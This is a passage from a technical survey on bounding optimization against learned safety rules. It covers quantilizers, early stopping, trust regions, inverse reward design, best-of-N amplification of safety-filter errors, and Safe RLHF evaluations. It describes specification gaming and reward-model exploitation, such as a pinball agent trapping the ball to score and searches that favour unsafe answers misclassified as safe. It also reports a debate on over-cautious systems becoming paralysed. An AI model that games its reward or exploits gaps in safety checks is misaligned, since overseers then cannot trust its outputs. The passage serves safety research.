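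### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind in 2016, using an agent called a quantilizer. It takes a trusted distribution of behaviour, such as the plans a careful operator might produce, and a fraction q. It ranks the plans by reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks a plan from that fraction at random, weighted by its probability in the trusted distribution. It imitates the operator when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer over the plans the operator might produce as q approaches 0.

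Write D(a) for the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The plans it keeps have a total trusted probability of q, so it must multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No plan gains by more than that factor, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over all plans:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

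The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted cost. Suppose 0.1% of the operator's plans violate the true safety criterion, q is 5%, and c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The quantilizer then violates the criterion at most 0.001/0.05 = 2% of the time. It reaches 2% only if all the violating plans are among the top 5% by reward. If the plan with the highest reward violates the criterion, a maximizer chooses it every time.

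The bound holds even if nobody knows c. It covers missing clauses, misread predicates and anything else that the operator rarely gets wrong, whether or not the specification is written in logic. A similar bound applies to systems that pick the best of N candidate answers. The returned answer is one of the N draws, so the chance that it is unsafe is at most N times the reference policy's rate of unsafe answers. With 20 candidates and a rate of 0.1%, the bound is again 2%, but with 1,000 candidates it reaches 100% and gives no protection.

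A quantilizer can also choose among the plans that a learned specification accepts. In the earlier example, the specification accepted 100 plans, two of them unsafe. With q = 20%, the quantilizer picks from the best 20, so the risk of picking an unsafe plan is at most 10%. With q = 5%, it picks from the best five, and the risk could be as high as 40%. The quantilizer can multiply the share of unsafe plans among the accepted ones by up to 1/q, so the specification helps only if it rejects a larger fraction of unsafe plans than of harmless ones.

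The bound limits the benefits too. If the operator would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer can choose it half the time only if q is at most two in a million. The expected harm could then be 500,000 times what it would be if the operator chose the plan.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, lists other weak points. Quantilizers depend entirely on the trusted distribution, and they do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a shelf falls only if a robot bumps it on ten trips in a row. The operator bumps it by chance on half of all trips, so it falls in one of every 1,024 sets of ten trips on average. If bumping saves a little time, a robot that quantilizes each trip separately with q = 50% will bump the shelf every time, so the shelf will certainly fall. A robot that quantilizes over whole sets of ten trips with the same q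 will knock it down in at most one of every 512 sets on average. But planning a whole period as a single decision gets harder as the period gets longer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward and an unstated part, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on the unstated part on average. If the unstated part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on it. If it can be positive, the guarantee weakens. Suppose half of the operator's plans gain 10 on the unstated part and the other half lose 10. The average is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 50% may keep only the losing half. The k/q bound does apply to safety violations, because a plan can't have fewer than zero of them.

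Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with rewards that an optimizer could game. In a pinball game, for example, an optimizer could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded runs per task, and they beat the reward maximizer on true performance in all three. They did much better than plain imitation only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, and only with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a driving task. The pinball result is disappointing because the unstated part of the goal was a penalty for using the trick, which is much like a safety rule, and because pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

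### A geometric stopping rule

An optimizer can also search in the ordinary way and stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when it should stop. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each state–action pair, and the points that policies can reach form a flat-sided solid. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that pair. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space, and a policy's expected reward is higher the farther its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

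Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. At some point the path hits a face of the solid and has to turn and follow it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Each later turn takes the path farther from the proxy's direction, so more optimization makes a fall more likely.

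Suppose the angle between the two rewards is known to be at most θ, and the path is currently at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the path, and it is certain not to fall only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The optimizer should therefore stop when this gain drops below sin θ times its largest possible value. For θ = 30° the threshold is one half. A path at 50 degrees to the proxy still makes 64% of the largest gain and can continue. A path at 70 degrees makes 34% and has to stop, because the true reward might be 100 degrees away. (Anyone who implements the rule should follow the theorem, since the paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed.)

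In 30,400 tests on small artificial worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also depends on a correct θ, because if the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The rule only partly carries over to learned constraints. A limit on average cost, like the one Li and colleagues used, is a flat cut through the solid, and an error in the learned cost tilts that cut by an angle θ. An optimizer that moves along the tilted cut incurs no extra learned cost, but its true cost can rise in proportion to the distance travelled and to sin θ. This gives a limit on how far the optimizer can move, but a small angle does not rule out a serious error. If the true cost is 1 for each of 100 hazards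 and the learned cost misses one of them, the two cost directions differ by only about 6 degrees, yet a policy that seeks out the missed hazard incurs its full true cost and no learned cost. Temporal-logic rules are a worse fit because they depend on the order of events, so the state would first have to include a record of progress through the formula.

### Whether anyone can find the breaking point

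Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can calculate in advance where optimization starts to do harm. As noted earlier, the answer can depend on whether the goal or its discrepancy from the proxy has the thicker tail. Comparing the two would require the goal in mathematical form, and anyone who had that wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default because a general-purpose AI can depart from people's wishes in many ways that the proxy leaves open. They propose limiting optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain point.

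This is a good argument for having a limit, but it doesn't help much in choosing one, because nobody can measure a margin from a point they can't locate. The claim is also too strong for cases where people can check the true outcome with some effort. Gao and colleagues could predict the decline, but only because their gold model made it easy to measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert evaluations of behaviour. The argument is strongest for harms that are too rare or too serious to sample.

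Quantilizers partly avoid this problem because the bound requires only the violation rate of trusted behaviour, which people can measure before optimization begins. If an operator completes 3,000 runs without a violation, the rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Low rates of catastrophe are much harder to verify. To keep the risk below one in a million with q = 5%, the trusted rate must be below one in 20 million, and showing that would take about 60 million runs without a catastrophe.

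### Keeping an optimizer near its data

Operations researchers, who use mathematical optimization to plan deliveries, diets and treatments, have run into the same problem with learned constraints. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) designed food baskets for a simplified version of the World Food Programme's operation in Syria. Their optimizer had to find the cheapest basket that met nutritional requirements and that people would be willing to eat. They learned the palatability constraint from 121,589 simulated baskets, each scored between 0 and 1, and required a predicted score of at least 0.5. Because a known formula generated the scores, they could check the true palatability of every basket the optimizer chose.

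They compared the models' mean squared errors on ordinary held-out baskets with the errors on 100 optimized ones:

| Model of palatability | Ordinary baskets | Optimized baskets | Optimized baskets within a trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

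For the gradient-boosted trees, the typical error grew from about 0.08 to 0.5, which is half the scale and makes a limit of 0.5 meaningless. The error grew because the optimizer chose baskets unlike those in the data, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The cheapest baskets tend to lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow.

The trust region in the last column restricts the optimizer to the convex hull of the data, meaning baskets that are weighted averages of observed ones. This returned most of the errors to near their ordinary level. The remedy is simple, but *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Optimization over Pre-Trained Predictive Models* notes that only a few papers on this kind of optimization mention the need for a trust region.

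A convex hull can contain unsafe gaps. If some drivers pass a tree on the left and others pass it on the right, the average of their paths runs into the tree. Maragno and colleagues therefore recommend grouping the data into clusters, with a separate hull for each. With 50 clusters, the baskets cost less than 0.25% more on average. The boundary also doesn't have to be strict. When they let the optimizer go slightly outside the hull, costs fell, and true palatability stayed around 0.5 up to a certain distance.

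They also trained 25 decision trees on different samples of the data and compared requiring all of them to accept a basket with requiring only half. The stricter rule raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by only 2.5%. However, trees trained on samples of the same data may all be wrong about the same unusual basket.

Staying near the data doesn't make up for a missing constraint. In a second study, Maragno and colleagues chose chemotherapy regimens for groups of patients in past clinical trials, again within a trust region. Under the treatments the patients were given, 81% of groups were within the limit for blood toxicity. That share fell to 71% when the study limited only the overall rate of severe side effects, and was 82% when it set a separate limit for each side effect. These outcomes are predictions from a set of models, since nobody received the new regimens. The trust region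 also ruled out any combination of drugs that no earlier trial had used, which is a sensible precaution for patients but prevents the program from finding better new combinations.

### Satisfying every rule that fits the data

Most of the learning methods described so far produce a single specification, although many others would fit the demonstrations equally well. A more cautious system keeps all of them and looks for a plan that none of them forbids. If the true rule is among the candidates, such a plan is safe however hard the optimizer searches.

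In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) show how to find the candidates for robot arms and drones. They assume that no small change to a demonstrated path would improve it without breaking a constraint. If a path bends where a straighter one would be better, something must be blocking the straighter one. Their method finds every arrangement of box-shaped obstacles that would explain all the bends. It counts a state as guaranteed safe only if every arrangement leaves it free.

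These guaranteed-safe states may be too few or too disconnected to form a path to the goal. For a robot arm in a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to reveal every obstacle. Chou and colleagues therefore accept a plan that is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, given the remaining candidates and how likely each one was to begin with. As the robot carries out the plan, it senses obstacles, eliminates the candidates that turn out to be wrong and plans again. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends this approach to obstacles that would take too many boxes to describe, such as a tree that a drone has to fly around.

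Allowing a small probability of violation gives the optimizer something to exploit. If the initial probabilities are right, a harder search does no damage, because the 1 − ε probability of safety already accounts for everything the robot has observed. If they are wrong, the best-scoring plan that appears to be 98% safe is likely to be less safe than it appears.

The same approach works for temporal logic. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) gives the robot a set of formulas, each with a probability, and offers four definitions of what it means to satisfy the set. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a robot that is laying a table and assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to two formulas, unsure which is correct. The robot does best to put down the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

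To obey both "never touch water" and "dry off between touching water and recharging," the grid robot must stay out of the water. This is a minor restriction if there is a dry route. But as the system considers more formulas, fewer behaviors satisfy all of them, and with a rich enough grammar the only one left is replaying a demonstration.

### Terrain that the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same caution to a hand-written reward. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass, and writes a reward for a training world that contains only these kinds of terrain. The robot then enters a world that also contains lava, which the reward doesn't cover.

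Instead of taking the reward literally, the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that the designer was likely to choose a reward that produced good behaviour in the training world. For a possible true reward with weights w, the probability that the designer would write the reward w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under w, of what a robot following w̃ does in training)

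where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training world had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains the designer's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains unsure about lava, while it is fairly confident about dirt and grass.

The robot then picks the path with the best worst case. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the robot considers three possible values for a lava tile: −10, 0 and 10. A three-step route across one lava tile is worth −13, −3 or 7, and a six-step detour is worth −6 whatever the value of lava. The robot takes the detour because its worst case is −6 rather than −13. If it maximized the average instead, it would drive into the lava, because the short route averages −3.

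In simulations, this robot avoided lava far more often than one that optimized the reward as written. It also did so when no input was labelled "lava" and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each tile. The method did much worse when every tile was first sorted into dirt, grass or target by a classifier that had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as target. This matters for logical rules with learned predicates, because a planner that receives only "person" or "no person" has no information about how uncertain the detector was.

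The method also relies on the designer having noticed everything that happened in training. Suppose the training world did contain water, the robot drove through it and then recharged, and the designer forgot to object. The robot would treat the lack of objection as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it driving through water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the method can't be expected to work unless one of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

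They acknowledge that a robot of this kind also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Its caution depends on the reference point for comparing rewards. If every candidate reward values the starting position at 0, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, which they regard as desirable. In their tests, however, comparing rewards with typical behaviour in training worked better. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper in the same line of work, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

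### Whether caution leads to paralysis

Staying put may be fine for a robot on a grid, but a powerful AI system that does nothing is useless. When Dalrymple and colleagues presented Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024, one reader objected that a system that acts conservatively under many possible safety specifications would probably be paralysed. It might do nothing, or it might lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. Such lock-in could be bad even if the system worked as intended, because safety specifications describe what to avoid and omit most of what makes a future desirable.

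Having many specifications makes the first problem worse. If each of 1,000 possible rules independently forbids 1% of plans, only about four plans in 100,000 satisfy them all, and doing nothing may not be one of them. For a car on a motorway, one plausible rule may forbid stopping and another may forbid driving on, leaving no acceptable plan.

Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail, but replied that some valuable tasks are narrow enough to avoid this. For example, robots could install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and speak to people only from a tightly structured script. Dalrymple conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

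Dalrymple replied to the concern about locking in the future that a reasonable safety threshold, such as one catastrophe per thousand years, requires far less control. The system could also have an objective that penalizes unnecessary control. For example, of all the ways the coming week might go, some include solar panels being installed. The system would have to make the real week resemble those weeks as closely as possible. If it also closed nearby roads to prevent accidents, it would be penalized, because the roads stay open in most of those weeks. The time limit on the score, already one of Dalrymple's conditions, would be a further safeguard.

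The critic still objected that people might hate most of the futures that avoid a catastrophe as the specification defines it. The penalty on unnecessary control could also backfire, because people want many things from the future that no specification mentions, and the system would have no reason to secure them. If nothing after a certain date counts, the guarantee also ends on that date.

The solar-panel example avoids some of these difficulties by keeping the task small. It still needs a predicate for harming an animal, and a conservative one might forbid digging anywhere beetles live. Dalrymple's reply doesn't explain how to tell in advance which tasks leave a cautious system enough room to act, or how much doubt the system can safely ignore when it would otherwise be unable to act.

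## Whether small errors in a learned constraint stay small under strong search

A safety model that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers may still fail badly if an optimizer tends to select the answers the safety model gets wrong. Wachi and colleagues study this risk in a system that filters N candidate answers and returns the accepted one with the highest learned reward. They separate the risk into contamination, which is the share of unsafe answers among those the filter accepts, and amplification, which is the further increase in risk when the reward model ranks those unsafe answers above the safe ones.

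In the earlier example with 100 accepted plans, the unsafe plans always earned the most reward, so a harder search was bound to find them. Wachi and colleagues also cover the more realistic case where the rewards of safe and unsafe answers overlap.

### How ranking can favour the filter's mistakes

Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer that passes the filter. For N independent draws and any score t, the probability that the system returns an unsafe answer is at least

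(1 − Ψ_A(t))ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))ᴺ

This is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe accepted answer does, so an unsafe answer must win. For any score s, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is also at most

1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))ᴺ + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))ᴺ

because an unsafe answer can't win if a safe accepted answer scores above s and no unsafe accepted answer does.

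Suppose 1% of all draws are false acceptances that outscore every safe answer. If t is the highest safe score, then Ψ_A(t) is 0 and Ψ_B(t) is 0.01, and the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The system therefore returns an unsafe answer with probability about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

The bounds are also informative when the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlap. If 1% of draws are unsafe accepted answers above some score and 0.1% are safe accepted answers above it, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 57% of the time at N = 100. If instead 5% of draws are safe accepted answers above some score and 0.01% are unsafe accepted answers above it, the system returns an unsafe answer at most 1.6% of the time at N = 100.

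As N grows, the winning score rises, and fewer answers, safe or unsafe, can reach it. Wachi and colleagues prove that an unsafe choice eventually becomes almost certain if a threshold can rise with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve that is wider for unsafe accepted answers than for safe ones and the true rewards stay within a fixed range. The result holds however rare the unsafe answers are, although rarer ones require more draws.

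The theorem assumes this difference in width without explaining it. One plausible reason is that an unsafe answer strange enough for the safety model to rate it as safe may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. But the condition can easily fail, and it may hold for only some prompts. If it holds for 10% of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe answers eventually reaches at least 10%.

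### What average accuracy leaves out

Wachi and colleagues use a two-answer example to show that the safety model and the reward model can both be almost perfect on average and still fail together. The language model gives the unsafe answer with probability ε, and the safety model scores that answer exactly at the threshold b, so the answer passes. The two answers have the same true reward, but the reward model overrates the unsafe one by a small amount ξ. The root-mean-square errors are b√ε for the safety model and ξ√ε for the reward model, and both shrink to zero with ε. The system still returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

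With ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.95, the safety model classifies 99.99% of draws correctly, and its root-mean-square error is below 0.01. But after about 30,000 draws, an unsafe result is 95% likely. The size of the reward error ξ doesn't matter, because any advantage ranks the unsafe answer first.

A better filter still helps, because the risk over N draws is at most N times the false acceptance rate. Cutting that rate tenfold therefore allows ten times as many draws at the same bound. But no positive false acceptance rate guarantees safety for an unlimited search. A developer could also improve the filter's average accuracy without reducing the risk, by correcting mistakes that the reward model would never have ranked first. To predict the risk, the developer needs to know how often unsafe answers pass the filter and receive very high rewards.

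### A simulation and a test on language models

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the process with three kinds of answer. The reward model's errors follow a bell curve, with the spreads shown below.

| Kind of answer | Share of draws | True reward | Spread of the reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe and accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

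With one draw, the system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time, excluding cases where the filter rejected everything. With 8,192 draws, it did so 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. A set of 8,192 draws contains about 82 unsafe accepted answers and 3,200 safe ones. Because the errors are five times as large for the unsafe answers, the highest learned reward among them is typically about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 among the safe ones.

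The control runs show that a large search isn't dangerous in itself. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe answers the same error spread of 0.2, the rate of unsafe answers fell to zero by N = 32, because the safe answers really were better and ranked higher. With a spread of 0.6 for the unsafe answers, the rate at N = 8,192 was 0.697. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the rate near its starting level at every N.

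The effect was much smaller in real language models. The researchers took 714 harmful prompts from three public collections and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. Another classifier, from the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, stood in for the true safety criterion. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the answers, the filter and the safety labels the same.

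| | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Because the filter accepted no safe answer | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Because an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) With more draws, the filter nearly always accepts at least one safe answer, so the risk of having no safe answer to choose almost disappears. With Beaver, this decrease is smaller than the increase in the risk that an unsafe answer is chosen over a safe one. A separate judge, GPT-5-mini, also gave the chosen answers lower scores for safe helpfulness as N rose, even though their Beaver scores went up.

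The reversal with Skywork shows that the filter's error rate doesn't determine whether a harder search makes the selected answers less safe. Beaver's highest scores went more often to unsafe answers, while Skywork's went more often to safe ones. This finding is limited to 256 draws, and the trend could reverse in a larger search if a few unsafe answers have extremely high Skywork scores.

Beaver's training may explain part of the difference. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *Safe RLHF* and asked annotators to judge helpfulness separately from harm. In their example, someone asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete answer counts as more helpful than a refusal. A reward model trained on such judgements will tend to rank compliance with a harmful request above a refusal, so preventing harm depends entirely on the safety model. Wachi and colleagues don't test this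 explanation.

They repeated the Beaver experiment with another filter, ShieldGemma, set to accept about the same share of answers as Llama Guard. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. These percentages exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every answer, and the share of such prompts fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. If those prompts are counted as safe, the increase is larger, from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%.

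The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the experiment only measures disagreement between two safety models. If HarmBench wrongly flags some detailed but harmless answers, and Beaver gives better scores to detailed answers, then part of the increase comes from labelling errors. The researchers don't treat either classifier as ground truth.

The theorems also require independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent that revises its answer after seeing a score, or a tree search that extends its most promising branches, keeps changing the distribution it samples from. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods would amplify filter errors more strongly, but they don't show it.

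### A limit that doesn't depend on N

Their remedy is to limit how far the final choice can depart from the accepted answers as a whole. Let ρ(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference policy once the filter has removed the rejected answers, and let π(y) be its probability under the final selection rule. The coverage coefficient is

C = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y)

It equals 1 if the system picks among accepted answers without looking at the reward, and it rises as the choice concentrates on fewer of them. For example, C is 100 if the system only ever returns answers from a particular 1% of the accepted distribution. If κ is the share of unsafe answers in that distribution, then

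|unsafe share of final choices − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, at most 11% of the final choices can be unsafe, however many answers the system draws. The theorem applies to any selection rule with a known C, but it can't reduce κ, which depends on the filter.

Wachi and colleagues also propose a rule that keeps C small, called constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips learned rewards to a fixed range, so that one absurdly high score can't dominate, and then maximizes

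expected clipped reward − (β/2)(C − 1)

The solution drops answers below a cutoff and picks randomly among the rest, with weights that increase with distance above the cutoff. C can't exceed 1 + (range of clipped rewards)/β, so a larger β means more caution. In the simulation, β = 1 kept the rate of unsafe answers between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With β = 0.02, the solution behaved more like ordinary maximization, and the rate reached 15.2% at N = 8,192.

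The guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the simulation κ is 2.5% and the clipped rewards range from 0 to 4, so with β = 1 the theorem allows up to 34% of choices to be unsafe. The proof also shows that no answer's probability can grow more than fivefold under these settings, which gives a tighter limit of at most 12.5% by the same reasoning as the bound for quantilizers.

On the real prompts with Beaver, constrained pessimistic sampling kept the unsafe-answer rate closer to that of random choice than maximization did. With Skywork it did worse than maximization, returning unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256 compared with 6.8%. Skywork ranked safe answers higher, so a rule that follows the ranking less closely loses some of that benefit. A designer who doesn't know whether the reward model favors safe or unsafe answers might still accept this increase, since it was only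 about two percentage points, while the harm from maximizing a reward model that favors unsafe answers has no such limit.

### What the training guarantees cover

Developers can also train a model against a learned safety rule. Training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy, but the penalty alone doesn't rule out amplifying small errors in the rule. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are unsafe but accepted by the rule, training can produce a policy that always gives such answers at a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-N reaches about the same divergence with 256 draws.

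Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and also judged which of two answers was more harmful. The cost model learned from both kinds of judgement, and a score of zero marked the boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. If nine answers each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is far over the boundary.

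Later papers offer firmer guarantees about the learned cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model under a deliberately strict limit, then test it on new prompts. If the upper confidence bound on its average cost exceeds the limit, the procedure returns no model. They prove that the probability of returning a model over the limit is at most a user-chosen δ. The proof assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the average cost in the test follows a bell curve.

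They also checked the guarantee in practice. With δ = 10%, none of 30 training runs produced a model over the limit. This is good evidence that the statistics work, although it is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. But they used the same cost model to guide the training, run the test and evaluate the final result. Testing on new prompts can reveal that a model did well only on its training prompts, but not that the cost model underrates a certain kind of harm, because it underrates that harm in the test too.

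The meaning of the zero limit is uncertain in the 2025 method, which trains the cost model only on comparisons between pairs of answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 20 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well and raise the average cost by 20. Dai and colleagues fix the position of zero with safe and unsafe labels, which the 2025 method omits.

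Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize comparisons for a different reason. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause a safe answer to be classified as unsafe just because the others are safer. They found that the Safe RLHF cost model also reacts to alarming words. It wrongly gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that declined to explain lock-picking and suggested calling a locksmith. They report that harmful answers without such words can pass.

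They replace the comparisons with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, which agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. They also replace the adjustable penalty weight with a fixed weight λ that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

maximize average reward − λ · max(0, average learned cost − limit)

According to their theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. Such rewards can differ by 2R, however, so λ needs to be at least 2R/ε. For example, with R = 1 and a permitted excess of 0.01, λ should be at least 200. They use a moderate fixed weight and don't calculate R, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained. They state that the method enforces safety on average, not for each answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 8% of cases in which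 the classifier and people disagree.

#### Controlling the worst outcomes

Li and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots showed that an average can hide a few disastrous runs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of a model's learned costs with that of the reference model. The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and adds up the improvements at each point. Designers can give more weight to the worst outcomes, for instance by counting only the most harmful few percent of answers.

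The constraint requires the weighted improvements to reach a chosen total, but it does not count points where the new model is worse. With equal weights and a required total of 10, a model could pass by lowering the cost of the safer half of its answers by 20 while making its worst answers more harmful. The theorem guarantees that overall risk falls by the required total only if no such deterioration remains. According to the paper, this deterioration typically vanishes as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. Because the costs are learned, even a strict limit on the worst 1% of answers would miss an answer that the cost model wrongly places among the safest.

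### What other judges found

Human labels provide the clearest evidence that training against a learned cost can reduce real harm. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People also rated the final model more helpful, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

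However, each round used new cost and reward models trained on fresh answers from the current model. From the second round onwards, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded. Gaps found in one round became training data for the next, as in inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The fall in harm is therefore good evidence that repeated repair works, but it doesn't show what happens when training pushes increasingly hard against one fixed cost model. The cost models classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Each cost model was tested on different data, so the drop may only mean that the later answers were harder to classify.

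Later studies compare finished models, usually with another language model as judge. In the high-confidence study, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method less harmful than Safe RLHF on 46, more harmful on 29 and equal on 25. Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. These results suggest that the newer methods improve the answers and not only the scores they are trained to lower, but they don't show how often any of the models gives a dangerous answer.

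The 2026 study of whole cost distributions reports both the learned cost model's ratings and comparisons by an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini. The cost model rated answers to ordinary test prompts, while GPT-4o-mini compared answers to deliberately harmful prompts from HarmBench. The table shows four versions of the method. For comparison, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe.

| What the training constraint weighted | Safe according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4o-mini | More harmful |
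|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst outcomes | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| All outcomes, but the worst ones more (power weighting) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| All outcomes equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Outcomes around one chosen percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

According to GPT-4o-mini, the version with the best cost-model score had only a slim advantage, while the version with the worst score, which was below Safe RLHF's, had a larger one. This reversal may not be real, because the prompts differed and results varied by as much as ten percentage points between training runs. All the versions clearly beat the model from before safety training. Still, a few extra points from the learned cost model are weak evidence of which of two well-trained models is less harmful on difficult prompts.

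None of these comparisons traces harm as the pressure rises, as Gao and colleagues did for reward. The closest equivalent comes from a method that leaves the model untrained. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, draw several answers and choose the one with the highest value of

r − λc

where r is the learned reward, c is the learned cost and λ is the weight on cost. They set λ on a small set of prompts. Raising λ lowers the expected cost of the ideal policy for this score, so a simple search finds the smallest weight that meets the limit. Unlike a filter, this score has an exchange rate. For Llama 3.2 3B the weight came out at 0.6, so an answer with 10 more units of cost can still win if its reward is more than 6 units higher.

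The method kept the learned cost within its limit, and the researchers then compared cost weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project rated the answers as very harmful at 0 and much less harmful at 0.6, with little further gain at 2.0. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, its harmlessness ratings hardly changed with the weight. This suggests that the extra pressure on cost improved the learned score without making the answers noticeably safer.

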